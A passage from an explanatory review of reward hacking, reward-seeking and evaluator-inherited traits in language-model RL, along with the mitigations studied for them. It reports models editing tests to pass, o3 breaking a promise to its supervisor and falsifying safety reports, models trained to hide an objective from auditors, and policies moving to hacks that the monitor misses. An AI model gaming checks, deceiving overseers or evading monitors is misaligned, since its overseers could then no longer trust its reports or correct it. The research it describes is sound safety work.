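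He and colleagues suspect that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. They also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, but its scores on other problems still rose. Small-scale training therefore seems fairly safe for a model's general ability, though not for its answers to the training problems. The result also makes it less likely that correct majorities caused the gains elsewhere.

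Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes both the harm from adding problems and a collapsed model's tendency to give the same answer to all of them to the parameters that questions share. Sharpening each question separately doesn't explain either effect. Ding's model has $N$ questions with two possible answers each. Each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts the answers to all of them, as a general preference for a certain number might.

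A question's own parameter learns only when that question comes up, so it receives $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared parameter learns from every question. While the model is undecided, with less than about 79% on its favourite answers, a small accidental push towards one answer reinforces itself across all the questions. Once the model is confident in different answers to different questions, it resists such a push. Adding questions delays that confidence and gives the shared push longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems

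$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is now the size of the accidental push and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each answer. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a question sharpens at the model's initial confidence $a$, and $F^{*}$ is the greatest speed it can reach. With three samples per vote, the speed is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ when the favourite has probability $p$. A model that starts out less sure has a smaller $F(a)$, and so a lower critical number.

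In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and favourites that started at 62%, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Halving $\lambda$ made the critical number four to five times as large.

Ding then trained a small Transformer to identify which half of a six-digit input had the larger digit sum. A version designed to cancel any shared push never collapsed, and adding a shared parameter back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual cases poorly. Forecasts based on the network's state before this training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse.

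Rewarding the network for balancing the two answers across each batch stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different arbitrary rule. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the formula may explain the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems, but it can't be used to calculate that threshold.

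### When the initial majority is likely to be right

Self-reinforcement helps most reliably when the model's majority answer is usually right before training, but the vote can't establish whether it is. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the answer the model gives most often, but consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

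A model's existing knowledge is a better guide to whether these rewards will help. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had seen a great deal of mathematics and science in pretraining, improved on new problems under self-generated rewards, while Llama models mostly did not. To test whether pretraining was the reason, they further pretrained a small Llama model on mathematics and examples of worked reasoning, and it then improved under the same kind of reward.

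He and colleagues propose using the collapse to test how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. They train each candidate model briefly on majority votes and note the step at which almost none of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that step gained more from later training with an answer key, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. The researchers define the collapse by comparing rewards with the answer key, although they say the test needs no labels.

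It is also hard to stop training in time without a small labelled set. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using one to find when accuracy peaks. The same set can show, before training begins, how often the majority answer is right.

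## What the trained model takes over from its evaluator

Confidence rewards strengthen tendencies that the policy already has. A reward model or AI judge also introduces its own preferences, which the policy may keep after the developer removes the evaluator. More generally, the policy may also learn to work out what its evaluator rewards and do that.

### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one such habit through several generations of released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, typically in metaphors. The habit was stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was especially common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses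 but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons. OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was, but even a small, consistent one can add up over many updates, as the summarizer's length bonus did.

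The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes the growth from one model to the next to a loop, with stronger evidence for some steps than for others.

| Link in the loop | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | – |
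| The policy uses them more | Rising use with the Nerdy instructions | The reward caused the rise |
| The habit spreads | A similar proportional rise without the instructions | It spread from the Nerdy training |
| The policy's outputs enter later training data | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Earlier models with the habit wrote them |
| Fine-tuning strengthens the habit | A further increase in GPT-5.5 | The fine-tuning data contributed to it |

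OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used them more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from its training data, but the faulty reward could also have acted on it directly, because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the creature words filtered out of its data, would separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

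If the loop works as OpenAI describes, it is a case of self-reinforcement that began with a reasonable request for playfulness. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It has since removed the reward and filtered the data.

### Traits that pass through preference labels

A developer can search training data for "goblin", but some of an evaluator's preferences may leave no such trace. In 2025, researchers described *subliminal learning*, in which a model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model can pick up that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, although the numbers have no visible connection with animals. It differs from preference leakage, in which judges responded partly to a recognizable style.

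Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether a trait can also pass through a judge's choices when the judge writes none of the training text. They used two copies of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy, which this research calls the student, had neutral instructions and continued each list of numbers in five different ways. The judge's instructions said that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The researchers scored each continuation $c$ by how much more probable the judge found it with those instructions than with neutral ones:

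$$\Delta s(c)=\log p(c\mid\text{cat instructions})-\log p(c\mid\text{neutral instructions})$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then asked both to pick a favourite animal from a list of five. When the judge favoured cats, the student trained with DPO on the original labels gave cats a higher probability than the swapped student did on 82% of the questions. The corresponding figure was 96% for a judge that favoured lions and 52%, about chance, for one that favoured pandas.

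Repeating the process does not reliably strengthen the trait. In a second round, the trained students wrote the new number sequences. Training only to imitate the preferred sequences increased the difference between the two students by 42% to 65%, depending on the animal, but DPO reduced it by 28% to 87%.

This method also isolates the trait far more than ordinary judging would, because subtracting the neutral score removes most other influences on the judge's choice. When the researchers had the judge name the sequence it preferred, the results became weak and inconsistent. When the judge was only instructed to love cats, the student with the original labels never favoured cats more than the swapped student did. A judge that had also been fine-tuned to love its animal did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but not for cats (2%).

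### Traits that pass through scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO on one judge's full score, without the neutral judge. The students were small Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each judge was the student's own starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. The students wrote only lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, and the reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. Lists that broke the rules, for example by naming one of the animals, got the lowest reward in their group.

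GRPO changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same parameters and prompts, but one judge loved sloths, for example, and the other loved lemurs. Let $B$ be a student's average log-probability of naming the sloth minus that of naming the lemur, over 40 questions. The measure of transfer is half the difference between the changes in $B$:

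$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

A positive $S$ means the two students have moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. The experiment tested 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of making a judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed a check that the student could write valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so roughly one of the 17 could be a false alarm. In all 17, the students moved in the expected direction, and in six of those they had written only numbers.

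The effects were small. In these 17 cells, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animal names differed by 2% to 18% between the paired students. The students' actual answers barely changed. Kim and Choi found a shift in two of the twelve cells where they sampled answers, which could easily be chance given the number of tests.

To find out which part of the reward carried the trait, they had both judges score every list and split the result into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$. They then trained on

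$$r=c+\alpha s$$

This is the ordinary reward when $\alpha=1$ and contains only what the judges share when $\alpha=0$. In the two cells they tested, setting $\alpha$ to zero removed the transfer, although the students changed as much overall as before. This is not very surprising, because without $s$ both students receive the same rewards, and $S$ measures only how the two differ. But it confirms that the difference between the judges caused the effect, even though that difference made up only a few percent of the variation in the reward. GRPO can amplify small differences of this kind. Replacing the scores with simple ranks made no detectable difference to the transfer.

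### Why some traits arrive and others do not

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a trait can fail to pass any of them. The *emission* stage requires the judge's preference to change its scores by more than scores usually vary between judges that love the same animal. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers slightly preferred larger or smaller ones. When the instructions said that the judge hated the animal, its preference for certain numbers mostly stayed the same. Much of the effect therefore comes from the animal's name appearing in the instructions, whatever the attitude towards it.

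*Absorption* depends on whether the lists that the judge favours happen to be ones that move the student towards the same animal. Suppose a judge that loves sloths slightly favours lists with many o's. Making those lists more probable changes parameters that the student also uses to answer questions about animals, and the change may favour the sloth or the lemur. For one small update of size $\eta$,

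$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $d$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for a list, and $k$ measures how far reinforcing that list would move the student towards the sloth. If $d$ and $k$ are unrelated, the terms cancel and nothing gets through. Kim and Choi measured absorption as the correlation between the two before training. It ranged from −0.47 to +0.42 across the cells, so some judges initially pushed their students away from the animal they loved. In a comparison of 35 cells, those with higher absorption tended to show more transfer (a correlation of about 0.5).

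*Transfer* is the sum of these small pushes over 80 updates. The student's lists change during training, and a judge that first pushed it towards the sloth may later push it towards the lemur. This limits what the theory can predict. The direction of the push late in training matched the final result in only 51 of the 102 pairs of runs that Kim and Choi recorded in detail.

The last stage, *behaviour*, requires the change to reach the words the student would use in an answer. With one pair of animals, the shift reached the capitalized singular name, which usually began the student's direct answers, and the student's choices moved slightly. With another pair, twice as much transferred, but the shift did not reach that form of the name and the student's choices stayed the same.

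When a different model was the judge, the process broke down at absorption. The scores from judges in the other model family still reflected the judges' preferences in 45 of 46 cells, but these judges favoured different lists, and no cell met the standard for transfer. None of the 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges met it either, though some of those judges came from the student's own family. The risk is therefore probably greater when a model judges its own outputs, as in self-rewarding, than when a separate model judges them.

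Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with traits that a developer would not want. They told one judge in each pair that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Transfer appeared in seven of twelve cells at some point in training and in six at the end, but in two of those six the students had moved against their judges' preferences. The clearest case was a Qwen student that described itself as harsher after training with a judge that loved harshness. Even so, the choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

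Absorption before training partly predicted transfer. The three cells with the weakest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine all started out in the predicted direction. The tests covered what the students said about themselves, not whether they gave ruder or harsher replies to ordinary requests.

The experiment shows that a score can carry a trait that is invisible in the text it rewards, but it is weak evidence about how much this matters in practice. The models were tiny, and the reward was the probability that the judge assigned to the text, whereas developers usually ask a judge for a mark or a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked for a verdict, most of the effect disappeared.

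### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about an evaluator, whereas none of these students needed to know that one existed. Such a model is hard to recognize while the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that does what the developer intends would behave the same way.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers is an unreliable way to test whether the model tries to please its grader. OpenAI asked a version of o3 from late in training for a random odd number, and ended the prompt with a description of a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. But when the newer GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader and a user, it treated the situation as a test and sided with the user. A model that does this may still be trying to please whoever is grading the test.

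Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs through training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint paper by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. Half said, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the other half said that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy could simply imitate an example.

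The conflict between the two preferences matters because, in early tests with only one preference, models that learned that one party liked comprehensions often assumed that others did too. A model that then wrote more comprehensions might have been trying to please the user.

Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often the first copy uses a feature $f$, having learned that the grader $G$ prefers it and another party $D$ prefers the opposite. The *grader gap* is

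$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the other party has more influence, and a gap near zero may mean that the model ignores both. Since a feature that is already very common has little room to increase, Højmark and colleagues mostly compare the logarithms of the odds instead:

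$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 3.0$$

By this measure, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.7, although it is only four percentage points.

### Testing the measurement on known models

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly identified that party for all three versions. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users. The invented documents may also make one party more convincing than another. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore more reliable than its absolute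 size.

Højmark and colleagues ran a more independent test on two models from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks where they could earn rewards by editing the tests that checked their code. The researchers compared each model with its original model, using the average gap in list comprehension use between the grader and three other parties.

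| Model | Average grader gap, original | After training to exploit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up the exploits more strongly. The documents about programming style never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than one trick.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately, because reward hacking is a kind of behaviour and reward-seeking is a way of choosing behaviour. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is reward hacking, even if it has no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model with an accurate grader may do exactly what its developer wants. The danger is that it would stop if it believed that the grader rewarded something else, or that nobody was grading.

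### Growth over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three features of programming style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and both directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

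Averaged across all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew very clearly during training against all three other parties, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The increase was not clear on every set of tasks. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the grader probably lost influence relative to users.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model needed an editing tool to complete a programming task, but it first had to promise its supervisor not to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished by any means. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

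| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before learning either belief, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Teaching it that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, but teaching it that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify safety reports. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, which makes its honesty unreliable when the grader is wrong or absent.

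The grader gap might have grown only because later versions were better at using what the documents had taught them, and they did mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. The gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis of programming style using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. But on each of ten task sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's outputs, which makes the check less convincing. Another possibility is that a model that programs better gives more weight to anything connected with code, including an automatic code grader. The researchers have not yet tested this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

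### What the grader gap leaves open

A large gap shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not why. A model might value high scores for their own sake, or want them so that training does not change its other goals. It might also regard the grader as the best evidence of what its developer wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and that they carry different risks. Models with these different motives could behave alike under supervision but differently without it.

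The o3 results also do not describe the model that OpenAI released, because the versions in the experiment had no safety training. They come from a single training run. The released gpt-oss-120b did lean towards the grader before anyone trained it to exploit tests, but this finding depends on the absolute size of the gap, which is the less reliable part of the measurement.

Other models show signs of taking account of graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it. Anthropic came closer to showing an effect with Claude Fable 5, whose behaviour changed and whose reward fell when researchers suppressed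 its internal representation of the grader.

### Training a model to exploit its reward model

Anthropic had earlier built a reward-seeking model on purpose, to see whether investigators could detect one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 reward model errors, such as favoring chocolate in any recipe and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They used fabricated documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first on example answers and then with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases.

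The later training rewarded the model for exploiting only 47 of the errors, but the model began to exploit the other five as well, which should not have happened if it had only learned 47 habits. Leaving out two other sets of five gave similar results. A model given the same training without the documents exploited the untrained errors much less, so the first model must have been using what it had learned about reward models.

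The researchers also tested errors that the model had never encountered. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with unnecessary blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The trained model sometimes added a block of code to its answer. It followed such preferences more often when an article attributed them to reward models than to, for example, mathematicians. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no distinction.

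Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and got a more mixed result. After DPO, the model exploited the five untrained errors more often. After supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained errors more but the untrained ones less. The researchers suspect that their filter left in examples where the model could have exploited an untrained error but did not, and that fine-tuning taught it to copy that behavior. With newly described errors, Llama distinguished only slightly between reward models and other parties, while Haiku showed an 11-point increase. A model can therefore generalize from particular errors to whatever it believes reward models like, but how far it does so depends on the model and the training method.

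Both groups also trained their models to hide what they were doing. In Anthropic's test, three teams with access to the training data discovered the objective, the fastest in 90 minutes. A fourth team, which could only converse with the model, had not found it after more than 70 hours of combined work. All three successful teams found the invented documents that described the errors. If a model had picked up its evaluator's preferences in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

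## Methods that keep the evaluator tied to the objective

Most remedies act before training ends, because it is hard to find out afterward what a model has learned from its evaluator. Some change the evaluator, and others change how its scores update the policy. Audits change neither and instead compare the policy with something outside the training loop.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the idea in 2023 with the gold-model design. The policy's reward can be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two discourage outputs that the reward models score differently, which are often unlike the models' training data.

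The benefit depends on how far the models' errors coincide. If each of $k$ reward models has an error of variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average score has an error of variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the summary that a single judge scored highest out of 1,000 had a true quality of 2.3. Averaging the scores of five judges with unrelated errors raises this to 3.0, close to the 3.2 that a perfect judge would find. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reach 2.56, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 2.65. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer summaries.

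Reward models that learn from the same comparisons share many errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) consider it hard, if not impossible, to avoid exploits using reward models alone, however a developer combines them. They cite a follow-up whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Zhou's result supports this view, since a panel of judges from three model families accepted more than half of a policy's wrong answers. Ensembles also take more compute, because every member has to score every output.

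### Retraining on the exploited patterns

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the policy's recent outputs. This helped in Pong and in *DeepSeekMath*, where the labels came from an outside standard. Baldo and colleagues tried it on a task with no such standard. Their policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, acted as a clinical counsellor, and their reward model learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists.

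During one training run, researchers listed patterns that the policy was exploiting and collected answers that showed them. They then built about 15,000 new pairs, in which the preferred answer showed none of the patterns and the rejected answer showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test comparisons as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%). A new policy trained against it still followed the overoptimization curve, and most of the patterns it exploited were new.

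To count as preferred in the new pairs, an answer also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, and no psychologist compared the new pairs. Any bias missing from the list of known faults could therefore pass into the retrained model. The result is good evidence that correcting known faults once is not enough, but it doesn't show what several rounds with fresh human labels would do.

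### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five updates, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reviews 32 recent answers and their reward scores, looking for undesirable patterns among the answers that training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description of the behaviour, and must have examples from at least two prompts to do so. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the active penalties, and each penalty triggered subtracts 0.5 from the reward model's score. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

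The researchers tested the method on counselling and on short stories, with separate benchmarks as the gold evaluators. Each run lasted 200 updates.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting a single reply with "Okay" does no harm, so a judge that sees one answer at a time would have little reason to mark it down. The model that proposes the penalties can detect the pattern because it compares answers across different prompts.

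Under Dynalize, the "Okay" habit grew just as fast until a penalty for it was added to the list. The method can only respond to patterns that have already appeared, and the most common ones never disappeared completely. It also needs a model to check every answer. In the main counselling results, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, so it could have favoured answers that avoided the patterns it had penalised. But Dynalize's advantage was about as large when another model, Kimi K3, marked the benchmark (4.06 against 3.54 at the end).

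### Adding checks that a program can run

A developer can mix a rule-based check into the judge's score when part of a task has a definite answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) did this for a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An AI judge marks each prediction on five criteria, for a total between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The team combined the two rewards in a ratio of nine to one.

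The policy had learned to praise itself in its predictions, for example by stating that the operation had succeeded and all fields were correct. Besides using the rule-based check, the team had the judge require an exact match wherever the output was predictable, and showed the judge only the predicted text, without the policy's reasoning. The team credits the rule-based check with anchoring the reward but reports no run without it, so its separate effect is unknown.

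A check with a tenth of the weight can also be outweighed by a judge swayed by flattery. If the ratio describes a weighted average, a wrong prediction that gets full marks of 25 from the judge scores 22.5, while a correct prediction that gets 20 from the judge scores only 20.5. The check decides the outcome only when the judge's marks for the two predictions differ by less than about 2.8 points.

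### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the most common limit on the update. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, but it can still affect which of two rewarded behaviours is more common after training. At the optimum of the trade-off described in the first section, two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had in the starting model, so an honest solution that starts out more common than an equally rewarded hack stays more common.

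The table applies that formula to two problems. A correct solution and a hack each earn a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. The starting model hacks 1% of the time on both problems.

| Problem | Penalty | Honest solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 30% of the time at first | Very weak | 97% | 3% |
| Solved 30% of the time at first | $\beta=0.5$ | 74% | 2% |
| Solved 0.1% of the time at first | Very weak | 9% | 91% |
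| Solved 0.1% of the time at first | $\beta=0.5$ | 1% | 7% |

A strong penalty keeps hacking rare on the hard problem but sacrifices about a third of the possible improvement on the easier one. A real run can do worse than this optimum, because once a hack works on hard problems, the policy may also use it on easy ones.

Early stopping limits the policy's movement by ending the run. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have closed nearly three-quarters of the final gap to Dynalize on both tasks, without any extra training. This estimate is somewhat too favorable to early stopping, because the best point was picked from several noisy measurements. Finding that point also requires a gold evaluator, because the reward model's own score was still rising.

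### Restricting the direction of the update

A KL penalty limits how far the policy's behaviour moves. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead limit the directions in which the policy's parameters can move. They compared the main direction of change in each weight matrix early and late in training. The average similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 (1 means identical) in a run without hacking, and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking.

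Their method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean examples. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by size, then finds the $K$ largest directions in which those steps moved the weights. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

The columns of $U$ are the $K$ trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. The update loses any component outside these directions.

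The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 3B, with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true performance with the loophole removed.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
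| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which was too weak to keep ordinary training from ending at zero. Two competing methods that smooth the updates without restricting their direction also ended at zero.

The restriction mainly kept performance from falling and raised its peak only slightly. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model almost as good, but there was little time to do so, since hacking took over within about 50 updates. Deng and colleagues describe their result as a delay in hacking. The runs with five and ten directions stayed free of it for about 200 updates. Allowing more directions lets the model learn more but also leaves more room for shortcuts. The study is preliminary and covers one small model. The method also needs clean examples whose directions suit the task, and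 it could block a useful skill that those examples don't involve.

### Why penalizing detected hacks can favour undetected ones

Taking away the reward for hacks that a monitor detects also changes how the other answers compare with the group. Suppose the policy writes ten answers to a programming problem. Six use a hack that the monitor detects, one uses a hack that it misses, one solves the problem honestly and two fail. Without a penalty, eight answers earn 1, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives the undetected hack an advantage of 0.5. If the penalty reduces the reward for the six detected hacks to 0, the average falls to 0.2, the standard deviation stays at 0.4 and the advantage of the undetected hack rises to 2.

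The honest solution and the hack get the same increase. Which one spreads depends on how easily the policy can repeat it, and a hack may work on every problem, including those the policy cannot solve.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this in Qwen3 8B. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it returned both its solution and the program that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first. Without a penalty, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it never replaced the test but removed the rule in about 26% of answers, so a developer watching only the monitor would have concluded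 that the cheating had stopped.

### Confining hacks to parameters that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. They add two small sets of new parameters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. Both are active while the model writes its answers in the main task. When the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the discard set, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both sets. After training, the developer deletes the discard set.

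The model always uses the discard set when training on the main task, so the researchers also train the keep set alone on an "anchor" task, which in this experiment was a set of programming problems that the model could not hack.

By the end of training, the full model still replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the discard set reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, matching the best alternative method. A control that updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one still left hacking in about 22% of answers, so deletion alone does not explain the result.

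GRAFT ignored most undetected hacks in this test because they rarely arose. Detected hacks kept their reward, so training gave the policy little incentive to produce others. In the group of ten above, GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average and gives detected and undetected hacks the same advantage, 1.25. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, some policies kept producing undetected hacks, but GRAFT still removed more hacking than any other method tested. Ward and colleagues suggest that the discard set may absorb what the two kinds of hack have in common, but they call their evidence for this weak.

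They also fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model whose training data had no hacks. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and GRAFT showed no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

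GRAFT can fail if the full model produces only hacks, because there are then no honest answers to reinforce. It may also lose useful skills that end up in the discard set. It often did somewhat worse on the intended task than a simple penalty, and without anchor training, performance fell almost to zero on two of the six toy tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, and their reinforcement learning tests used simple rule-based monitors instead of AI judges.

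### Penalties that worked better

Monitors can still help when a developer designs the whole setup with care. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3 4B on three tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In the programming task, the model could overwrite the tests. When it could solve 20% of the training problems at the start, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. With easier problems, of which it could solve 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 updates later on average. Extending these easier runs from 400 to 800 updates made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. This fits the KL example, in which hacks take over when honest solutions are rare.

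The researchers then improved the monitoring of two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The monitors were a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and an AI judge. With both monitors, they lowered the threshold for flagging an answer and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and with the probe they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them.

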